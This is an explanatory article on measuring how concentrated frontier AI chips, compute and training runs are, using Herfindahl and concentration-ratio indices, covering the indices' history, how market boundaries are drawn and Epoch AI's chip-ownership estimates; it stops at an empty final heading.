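# Measuring the concentration of frontier AI compute and training runs with Herfindahl and concentration-ratio indices

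## What concentration indices measure and where they came from

A concentration index is a single number that measures the extent to which a few holders account for most of a total. Economists developed these indices to study industries, where the holders are firms and the total is sales or output. Competition authorities use one of them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), to screen mergers. Researchers have recently applied the indices to artificial intelligence (AI), where the total might be the world's stock of AI chips, the computing power that the leading developers use, or the computation used to train the largest models.

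The economic reason to measure concentration is that a company that controls an input its rivals cannot buy elsewhere can raise the price or refuse to sell. The political reason is that this economic power can turn into influence over government, which then helps protect that power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives this loop as one reason to measure the whole AI supply chain.

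### Shares, ratios and squares

Every index in this family is calculated from each holder's share of a total. A company that owned 3 million of 20 million chips, for example, would have a share of 15%. In the formulas, $s_i$ is the percentage share of the $i$th-largest of $n$ holders, and the $n$ shares add up to 100.

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the $k$ largest holders:

$$CR_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

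With $k = 4$ this is the CR4. The choice of $k$ is a convention. Early American studies used the top four or eight firms and a British one used the top three, according to Rosenbluth's survey of the indices then in use, *Measures of Concentration* (1955). The ratio is easy to explain and requires data only on the leading firms and the industry total. But it doesn't show how evenly the leaders divide their combined share, or how many firms divide the rest. Changing $k$ can also reverse a ranking of industries. In 1947 the three largest American cigarette makers held a larger share of their industry's fixed assets than the three largest car makers held of theirs, but the largest car maker held a larger share than the largest cigarette maker. Such reversals were the exception. Across 26 industries, Rosenbluth found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the share of the largest firm and the share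 of the largest four.

The HHI uses every holder. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index is 100² = 10,000 when a single holder has everything and near zero when there are many tiny holders. Some papers write shares as fractions, so the index runs from 0 to 1 and 0.25 means the same as 2,500. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, repeat a legend that the larger scale came into use because antitrust officials at the US Department of Justice disliked squaring fractions.

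A figure like 2,820 means little by itself. In 1969 the economist Morris Adelman proposed turning it into a number of firms, the effective number:

$$N_e = \frac{10{,}000}{HHI}$$

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI. For example, four equal holders have 25% each, so their HHI is 4 × 25² = 2,500, and 10,000 / 2,500 = 4.

*The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, illustrates what squaring market shares adds by comparing two markets. In the first, one company has 50%, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. In the second, four companies have 20% each and twenty have 1% each.

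| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest shares | 50, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Other holders | twenty at 1% | twenty at 1% |
| CR4 | 80% | 80% |
| HHI | 2,820 | 1,620 |
| Effective number | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The CR4 is the same for both markets, but the HHI differs because the leader in Market A contributes 2,500 points. The twenty small companies contribute only 20 points in total, so missing data on them has little effect on the index. An error in the leader's share matters much more. If its true share were 45% instead of 50%, its term would be 2,025, and most AI companies do not publish the figures needed to determine which share is correct.

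### Fewness and unevenness

An HHI can be high because there are few holders or because the holders are unequal, and a little algebra separates the two. If all $n$ holders were equal, each would have $100/n$ percent. Write each actual share as that average plus a deviation, $s_i = 100/n + d_i$. Squaring and adding gives three terms. The middle one is $2 \times (100/n)$ times the sum of the deviations, and deviations from an average always sum to zero, so it drops out. What is left is:

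$$HHI = \frac{10{,}000}{n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s_i - \frac{100}{n}\right)^2$$

The first term depends only on the number of holders, and the second, the unevenness term, depends on how much their shares differ. Markets A and B both have 24 holders, so the first term is 10,000/24, or about 417, in each. The whole difference between their indices comes from the unevenness term, which is about 2,403 in Market A and 1,203 in Market B.

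High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, shows the opposite mix. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it, and Akimitsu reports an HHI of 4,174. Three firms with equal shares would give an HHI of 3,333, so only about 840 points come from the largest firm's lead, even though it has about 57% of the market.

The Herfindahl index combines the number of holders and the inequality of their shares into one number, so quite different situations can produce nearly the same value. Four equal holders give 2,500, while one holder with half of everything and fifty holders with 1% each give 2,550. Finding out whether one holder is dominant therefore requires looking at the individual shares as well.

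The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly apply to incomes, measures inequality alone. It is 0 when every holder has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder out of many has nearly everything. It doesn't measure how few holders there are, so a monopoly and an industry of a thousand identical firms both score 0. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) calculate both the HHI and the Gini coefficient for downloads of AI models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They use both on the grounds that the HHI emphasizes the market leaders, while the Gini coefficient treats all participants equally.

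The Gini coefficient and the HHI can give different impressions of how concentrated a market is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies both to a network of business ties between AI companies. In the computing and hardware part of the network, which has 740 companies, the Gini coefficient is 0.881, close to its maximum. The HHI is 0.054, or 540 on the larger scale, for an effective number of 18.4. The paper concludes that the supply chain is highly concentrated on every metric. The Gini coefficient fits that description, but the HHI does not fit it well, at least by the standard of the US agencies, which call a market highly concentrated only when its HHI is above 1,800. A long tail of barely connected companies is enough to produce a high Gini coefficient, so a high value is weak evidence that a few companies control the supply. Both figures are also based on business ties, and a company's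 share of ties is not its share of sales or chips.

### Why squares

Squaring the shares is a somewhat arbitrary, middling choice about how much weight to give the big holders. In 1977 Leslie Hannah and J. A. Kay generalised the effective number by letting the exponent vary. As the exponent falls towards zero, their measure approaches the number of holders, which is 24 in both example markets. At an exponent of two, it equals the effective number from the HHI, which is 3.5 for Market A and 6.2 for Market B. As the exponent grows without limit, only the largest holder matters, and the measure tends to 100 divided by that holder's percentage share, which is 2 for Market A and 5 for Market B.

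One argument for the HHI comes from ecology. In 1949 the statistician Edward Simpson published a measure of the diversity of species in a habitat, defined as the chance that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. For large populations, the formula is identical to the HHI on the 0 to 1 scale. Applied to chip ownership, an HHI of 1,620 means that two chips picked at random have about a 16% chance of having the same owner. Adajar and colleagues consider this the most intuitive foundation for the index.

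The other argument is economic and needs stronger assumptions. In a Cournot model, firms sell an identical product at one price, and each sets its output assuming the others will not change theirs. The industry's profit before fixed costs, as a fraction of its revenue, then equals the HHI (on the 0 to 1 scale) divided by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, this profit would be about 14% of revenue in Market A and 8% in Market B. This is the closest the index comes to measuring market power. Adajar and colleagues warn that this interpretation becomes unreliable where fixed costs are large and an extra unit costs little to produce, as with many digital and research-heavy products. A company that spends billions on training a model before it sells anything seems to fit this description.

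### From trade dependence to steel

The index comes from a study of trade between countries rather than of industries, Albert O. Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how states use commerce as an instrument of power. Hirschman worked out the conditions under which trade gives one country power over another, then compared the theory with the trading methods Germany had recently used. A large state could draw smaller partners' trade towards itself and exploit their dependence, since they had far more to lose if trade stopped.

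To test this with figures, Hirschman needed to measure how much of a small or weak nation's trade went to one or a few big markets. Measures of inequality were unsuitable because, Hirschman argued, where concentration means "control by the few", the number of elements matters as well as the inequality between them. A country that splits its exports evenly between two buyers is still very dependent on them, even though their shares are equal. Hirschman therefore used the square root of what is now the HHI. For Market A, that square root would be about 53 out of 100.

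In 1950 Orris Herfindahl used the sum of squares, without taking the square root, in a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University on the American steel industry. Adajar and colleagues write that Herfindahl was unaware of the earlier book, but according to Conversable Economist, the dissertation cites it in a footnote. Both could be true if Herfindahl found the book after devising the measure.

The confusion over the name goes back to Rosenbluth, a fellow student of Herfindahl's at Columbia, whose 1955 chapter credited the "ingenious measure" to Herfindahl alone. Rosenbluth publicly took the blame in 1961. By then other economists were calling it a Gini index, which was worse, because Hirschman had designed it to differ from Gini's. In a one-page note in the *American Economic Review*, "The Paternity of an Index" (1964), Hirschman set out the order of events and complained that the index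 was named after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

The index's change of subject had more lasting effects than its change of name. Rosenbluth's chapter defines concentration by its bearing on monopoly. In a footnote, Rosenbluth mentions President Roosevelt's belief that democracy cannot survive where economic power is concentrated, but excludes such "broad" concerns from the chapter's scope. Within ten years, a measure of one state's hold over another had become a measure of conditions for monopoly, and the standard interpretations still come from that second use.

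### What there is to count in AI

AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are processors specialised for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Counting chips would be misleading, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but more than 66% of the computing power.

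Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit performance. The unit measures a chip's peak speed on one kind of arithmetic, not how much useful work the chip does in practice.

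Most of the world's AI computing power, or compute, belongs to the largest data-center companies, called hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, though some writers leave Oracle out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that holds them, though that company often lets others use them. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising products, and outside customers who rent capacity through its cloud business. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Counting compute by owner therefore gives these two companies almost no share, while counting it by user places them among the largest.

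A separate dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), tracks the compute used by frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the leading level of capability. At its launch in autumn 2026, it covered five US-based developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers but had not yet included them.

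The last thing to count is the training run, the long computation that turns data into a finished model. Its size is measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip. A thousand chips running for a hundred days perform as many operations as a hundred thousand identical, equally busy chips running for one day, so training compute alone does not show how many chips the developer had. It also measures work already done, whereas chips can be put to new uses. Several governments nonetheless impose legal requirements on models whose training compute exceeds a set number of operations.

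## Choosing the market: which layer, which holders, which unit

Chips, computing power in use and finished training runs are different totals, so an index for one doesn't measure concentration in the others. The result also depends on who counts as a holder, the unit, the location, and whether the shares cover everything built so far or only the latest year's additions. These choices can change an index more than any plausible error in the data. For the frontier models released in 2025, Akimitsu's figures give a Herfindahl index of about 490 when developers are the holders and more than 4,000 when countries are.

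### Layers of the industry

AI production is a chain of stages, which Akimitsu calls layers. It runs from minerals and electricity through chips, cloud services and models to the people who use the models. An analyst can treat any of these layers as a market, and there are arguments for each.

Chips are relatively easy to track because they are physical goods that pass through factories and customs. But an analyst must choose between the shares of chip designers, led by Nvidia, and those of chip owners, led by the hyperscalers. Cloud revenue is easy to obtain because market researchers publish it regularly. However, it includes ordinary storage and web hosting and excludes the computing power that companies keep for themselves, so Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed capacity.

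Compute, whether owned or used, is the closest of these to what a developer needs to train and run a model, but outsiders have to estimate most of it. Model releases are public, so anyone can count them, but a simple count gives a small specialised model the same weight as the largest training run of the year. Usage shows whose models people rely on, though only a few platforms publish the data.

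The Herfindahl index depends heavily on which layer is measured. In Akimitsu's data it is 1,149 for model usage, 1,410 for cloud and 2,030 for chip-design software. It reaches 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working chip, and about 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The market for models looks crowded on its own, although everyone in it depends on ASML. Averaging the layers would not help, because a developer needs all of them and the supplier of one can refuse to sell even if the rest are competitive.

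### The hypothetical monopolist test

Competition authorities' standard method for drawing the boundary is the hypothetical monopolist test, which defines a market by customers' ability to switch to alternatives. The authority starts with a narrow group of products, such as rented time on Nvidia chips in the United States, and imagines that one company sold all of it. It then asks whether that company could profitably impose a small but significant and lasting price increase, usually 5%. If too many customers would switch to, say, rented Google TPUs, the authority adds TPUs to the group and repeats the test. Once the increase would be profitable, the group is a market and the authority can calculate shares within it. The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines also allow them to test for a worsening of other terms, such as quality.

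How many customers are too many depends on the profit margin. Suppose the monopolist rents out 1,000 chip-hours at $2.00 each, and each costs $1.20 to supply, so it earns $800. At $2.10 it earns $0.90 an hour and needs only 889 hours to make the same $800. The increase pays unless customers take away more than about 11% of the hours. For a price increase $x$ and a margin $m$, both as fractions of the original price, the break-even loss is:

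$$L = \frac{x}{x + m}$$

With a margin of 80% instead of 40%, the break-even loss for a 5% increase is just under 6%.

The test can go wrong when the price is already high. In 1956 the US Supreme Court accepted that du Pont, which made about three quarters of American cellophane, competed in a market for all flexible wrapping materials, where cellophane had less than 20%. Critics replied that buyers were ready to switch only because du Pont had already raised the price about as far as it could. Using the wider market reduces du Pont's contribution to the HHI from about 5,600 points to under 400. The test could make the same error with any AI chip that already sells far above its cost.

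For AI services, it isn't even obvious which price to raise. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu tracked the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do with software, and found that prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. When Zhu adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. A monopolist that froze its posted prices for a year might therefore look harmless, even though competition would have given customers the same quality for about half as much. The quality adjustment is fragile, since Zhu's estimate moved by 0.49 log points a year when benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions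 in training, were left out.

Akimitsu argues that the market boundaries in the AI supply chain are already settled, because users have no substitute for any layer. This is convincing for ASML's machines but less so for cloud, since a large customer can buy chips and build its own data center.

### A different boundary for control

Measuring control means identifying who could direct a large amount of computing power or withhold it from others. This may require a wider market boundary than customers' choices suggest. An authority might reasonably exclude the chips that Google reserves for its own work from a market for rented compute, because they have no customers who could switch, but Google can still use them however it likes. Two kinds of chip can also be counted together without being substitutes. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips cannot easily move to TPUs, which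 is a reason to define two markets, but a company that owns both kinds controls both.

In other cases the boundary should be narrower. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model within a few months needs many connected chips, and the same number scattered across thousands of offices would be of little use. A government that wants to seize or switch off chips can reach only those in its own territory, plus any that its allies or companies will hand over.

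The harm can differ too, even where the boundary is the same. China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips. A price test would certainly treat gallium as a market of its own, since buyers have almost nowhere else to go. But the effect of an input's price on the cost of the finished product equals the input's share of that cost. With $C$ as the unit cost, $p_i$ as the input's price and $\theta_i$ as its share of the cost, Akimitsu writes this as:

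$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about 0.1% to that cost, but losing the supply could stop production. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

### Companies, groups and countries

The holder can be a company, a corporate group or a country. Moving from a smaller unit to a larger one always raises the index. If two holders have shares $a$ and $b$, combining them changes the HHI by:

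$$(a + b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

Combining holders of 15% and 10%, for instance, adds 300 points to the Herfindahl index. So if each company is assigned to only one country, a country index cannot be lower than the company index for the same data. When AI is more concentrated by country than by company, only the size of the gap is informative.

Counting companies separately suits questions about day-to-day competition. Counting groups is better when a parent can give orders to its subsidiaries, which is why *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* merges DeepMind into Google. Partial ownership fits neither approach well. After Amazon bought a minority stake in Anthropic, the two remained separate holders but were no longer fully independent.

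The argument for treating countries as the holders is that a government can license, tax or requisition what is in its territory and can forbid exports. The weakness is that this treats everything in a country as if one actor controlled it. American AI companies compete hard with one another, so a high American share measures what the US government could control with enough legal authority and effort, not what it directs now.

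### How far published results diverge

The figures below all describe the AI industry. The one for business ties comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, and the others come from Akimitsu.

| What the shares count | Holders | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model releases | Developers | 2025 | about 490 | 20.4 |
| Business ties in computing and hardware | Companies | Nov 2022 to Oct 2026 | 540 | 18.4 |
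| Model usage on OpenRouter | Providers | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud revenue | Companies | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier-model releases | Countries | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier-model releases | Countries | Jan to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

OpenRouter is a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. The largest provider there had 19% of usage, and no other reached 16%. Akimitsu uses these shares as a stand-in for the whole model market but cautions that they are a snapshot of one platform. They probably understate concentration, because they exclude people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and because a platform built to make switching easy will attract customers who switch.

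Akimitsu counts small holders that a source lumps together as "other" in the total but does not square their combined share. This effectively assumes that they are all tiny, so the published index is a lower bound. If the lump were 10% of the market and belonged to one company, the true index would be 100 points higher. For cloud, the three largest companies hold 63%, which contributes at least 1,323 points, the minimum reached when each holds 21%. The other 37% therefore contributes at most 87 of the index's 1,410 points, which is believable if it consists of dozens of small providers.

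The country index rose from 2,977 to 5,539, but the last part of that rise depends on very little data. Akimitsu's sample, from Epoch AI, has 121 frontier models for 2023 and 164 for 2025. Of the 2025 models, Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) and American ones 68 (41%). Those two shares contribute about 4,040 points to the index, and the other 17 models can add at most another 107. The index therefore rose by a little over 1,000 points between 2023 and 2025, the two complete years. The 2026 figure of 5,539 covers only 23 models through July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries reproduces it exactly. With that split, moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200.

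*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* uses a completely different method to reach its low figure. The researchers began with 36 model developers and ran monthly Google searches for news of their deals and partnerships. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After removing organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status.

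The data seem accurate as a record of who deals with whom, but they ignore the size of each deal. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts as one tie, as does a modest software partnership. A company that sells enormous quantities to a few customers can therefore have a smaller share of ties than one that signs many small deals, and an HHI of 540 for ties is compatible with a near-monopoly in sales. The dataset also includes ByteDance's plan to buy about $14 billion of Nvidia chips, although the plan depended on American permission. Coverage is densest around the 36 developers that the searches started from.

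### Countries' shares of computing power

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, so customs records can show where most of them end up. In October 2026, Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's domestic production to calculate national shares. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

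The index follows directly:

$$72^2 + 10^2 = 5{,}184 + 100 = 5{,}284$$

This leaves 18% for the rest of the world. If many countries share it in small amounts, it adds almost nothing to the HHI. If no other country has more than China's 10%, it adds at most 164 points, which happens when one country has 10% and another has 8%. The HHI is therefore roughly 5,300 to 5,450, which gives an effective number of countries a little under two. Calling this a two-country race would be misleading, since the American share alone supplies at least 95% of the index.

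The index reveals little about which country is ahead. Akimitsu reports that Chinese models had about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American models 33%. Squaring and adding these shares gives 5,445, nearly the same index as for compute, where the United States leads.

National shares also depend on whether chips are assigned to countries by location, owner or user. The customs figures go by location. Counting by the owner's nationality would move chips in American-owned data centers abroad to the American total, and counting by the user's nationality would move chips that Chinese companies rent overseas to China's total. US export rules generally permit such rentals, and Epoch AI excludes them from its estimates of chip smuggling, which cover only hardware that physically entered China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of China's total compute,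 with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses electrical power as its unit and puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

Changing the geographic area used to define a market can reverse the trend in measured concentration. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

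### What is already there and what is new

The 72% covers everything since 2022. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share of new computing power was 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI data. The HHI for those additions is therefore at least 6,084, regardless of the split among the other countries.

The accumulated stock is the better measure of who could train or run models today. Additions give an earlier sign of where the shares are heading, but one large delivery can distort them. The two measures differ less for AI chips than they would in most industries, where factories last for decades. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which means that about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. Quarterly additions have continued to grow, doubling about every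 nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An index of the stock therefore mostly reflects recent purchases, and one that is a year out of date may miss most of the chips.

### The effect of the unit

何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. China adds 324 points to the country index if shares are measured by chip count, and 100 if they are measured by computing power. If the remaining chips were divided among other countries in the same proportions as the remaining computing power, the American share would be about 66% by count. The United States and China would then together add around 4,600 points to the index, instead of 5,284.

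Counting chips requires no judgement about performance, but the count becomes less meaningful as the chips change. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in units while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The effect can be even larger for companies. Nvidia accounts for half of all AI chips, which contributes 2,500 points to the HHI, but for 66% of computing power, which contributes about 4,360. Akimitsu uses analysts' estimates that one firm, presumably Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which would contribute about 7,400. Estimates like this may count sales revenue and may leave out chips, such as TPUs, that a company designs largely for itself.

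Money is a useful unit because one figure can cover chips, buildings, electricity and rented capacity, and because company accounts record it. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that designs its own chips, as Google does, avoids paying another designer's profit margin and may get more computing power for each dollar. Its share of spending would then be lower than its share of capacity.

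H100-equivalents avoid that problem and are probably the best general-purpose unit, but they rate chips only by peak speed. By such ratings, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI warns that the ratings may not reflect real-world performance. Inference, or running a finished model, also depends on how fast a chip can access its memory and exchange data with other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds both to the comparison. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the new measure and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

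A simplified example shows how this could affect shares. Suppose the world starts the year with 100 units of capacity by either measure and retires no chips. During the year, new chips add 160 units of 8-bit compute and 360 units of inference capacity, bringing the totals to 260 and 460.

| | Share at start | Share at end, 8-bit compute | Share at end, inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that buys nothing | 20% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
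| Newcomer that buys half of all new chips | 0% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The newcomer's chips contribute about 950 points to the HHI when measured by 8-bit compute and about 1,530 when measured by inference capacity. Switching to inference capacity would raise the industry's overall HHI if the largest holders bought most of the new chips, and could lower it if smaller holders were catching up. For countries, the growing American share of new chips suggests that the HHI would be higher by inference capacity than the 5,300 to 5,450 calculated from peak speed.

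## Computing the index for AI compute owned

A Herfindahl index for chip owners requires each company's share of the world's AI chips, but almost no company publishes how many it has. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips each vendor has sold, then divides them among the buyers using Nvidia's comments about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own accounts.

Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely. According to its *FAQ*, the aim is to describe which companies control AI compute, without strict legal or financial criteria. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a large Memphis data center run by the developer xAI (now part of SpaceX), but Epoch AI counts all the chips there as xAI's.

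### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate the number of chips from the revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's data-center division had $115.3 billion in revenue, including $102.3 billion from computing products. Most of the rest came from networking equipment. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue, subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, and splits the remainder among chip models according to what Nvidia has told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price.

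Nvidia doesn't publish its chip prices, so Epoch AI uses ranges based on press reports and analysts' estimates. For the B200, a chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the range is $33,000 to $42,000. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, which would pay for 262,000 to 333,000 chips. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, that is roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

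Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using Huang's figures instead would add about 850,000 H100e to the world total. That is only about 4% of the total, but as much as CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, owned at the end of 2025.

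Epoch AI uses different methods for the other vendors. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles physical design and manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's comments on its AI revenue, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a volume Amazon disclosed for Trainium chips, and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

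Together, the vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running. This lag has little effect on the index as long as it is similar for every owner. Google, for instance, had about 5 million of the H100e sold and 4 million of those running, a quarter of each total.

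### Splitting Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia does not name its largest customers, but it often tells investors how much they buy as a group. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership collects these statements. In the quarter ending in July 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for "hyperscalers", and its finance chief explained that these were its top five customers, which adds Meta to the list. The two percentages are almost the same, but the later one represents a decline in concentration because it covers five companies instead of four.

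Epoch AI splits the group's purchases using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that hyperscalers presumably don't buy. Epoch AI averages the analysts' estimates, then divides by 0.88 because data centers brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024. For example, Meta's 9.5% of total revenue becomes about 11% of data-center revenue.

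| | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

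The analysts' estimates end around January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI updates the shares by checking them against the buyers' capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to believe because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers that year. At about 13% of sales, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex grows slightly, so Epoch AI uses 13%.

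Oracle's capex was about $35 billion, roughly half of Meta's $72 billion. That ratio alone would suggest that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's sales. But Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capex on equipment, so Epoch AI raises the estimate to 7–8%. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle supplies for OpenAI, offers a rough check. At a 7–8% share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and about half of them would have gone to Abilene.

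Capex is less informative for Amazon and Google because Amazon's includes warehouses for its retail business and both companies spend heavily on data centers for their own chips. Even for Microsoft and Meta, the estimates depend on the method. When Epoch AI estimated their Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got shares of about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, two or three percentage points below the ones it uses.

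A share of revenue is still not quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less for each one. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$. Compared with the market average, each dollar they spend buys more chips by a factor of:

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5% to 10%. When $h$ is one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of revenue becomes about 22% of chips. Epoch AI applies these shares only to chips that Nvidia sold outside China, because American hyperscalers have no use for the weaker versions Nvidia designed for Chinese customers.

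### Custom chips and other owners

Epoch AI assigns every TPU delivered through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outside customers in that period. This rule has a large effect on the index, since TPUs provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e. In Nvidia's 2025 sales alone, Microsoft is the largest buyer and the five hyperscalers contribute about 830 points to the HHI. When all chips are included, Google is the largest owner and the same five companies contribute more than 1,230 points.

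The rule will not hold for 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which is aiming for one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts that gigawatt to about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips, but the ownership data exclude these chips because, according to Epoch AI, the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

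Epoch AI estimates how many chips CoreWeave has from the power capacity the company publishes. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip including servers and other equipment. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought new chips in the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and divides the added power by the watts each type needs. This gives 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips that were probably waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

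For xAI, Epoch AI uses the operating capacity of the company's two Memphis data centers, about 550,000 H100e. This probably understates what xAI owned, because some chips had arrived but were not yet running. Chinese customers form a single category, which combines the chips Nvidia and AMD officially sold in China with all of Huawei's output. The category leaves out smuggled chips, which is one reason it is smaller than China's 10% share by location.

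### The index at the end of 2025

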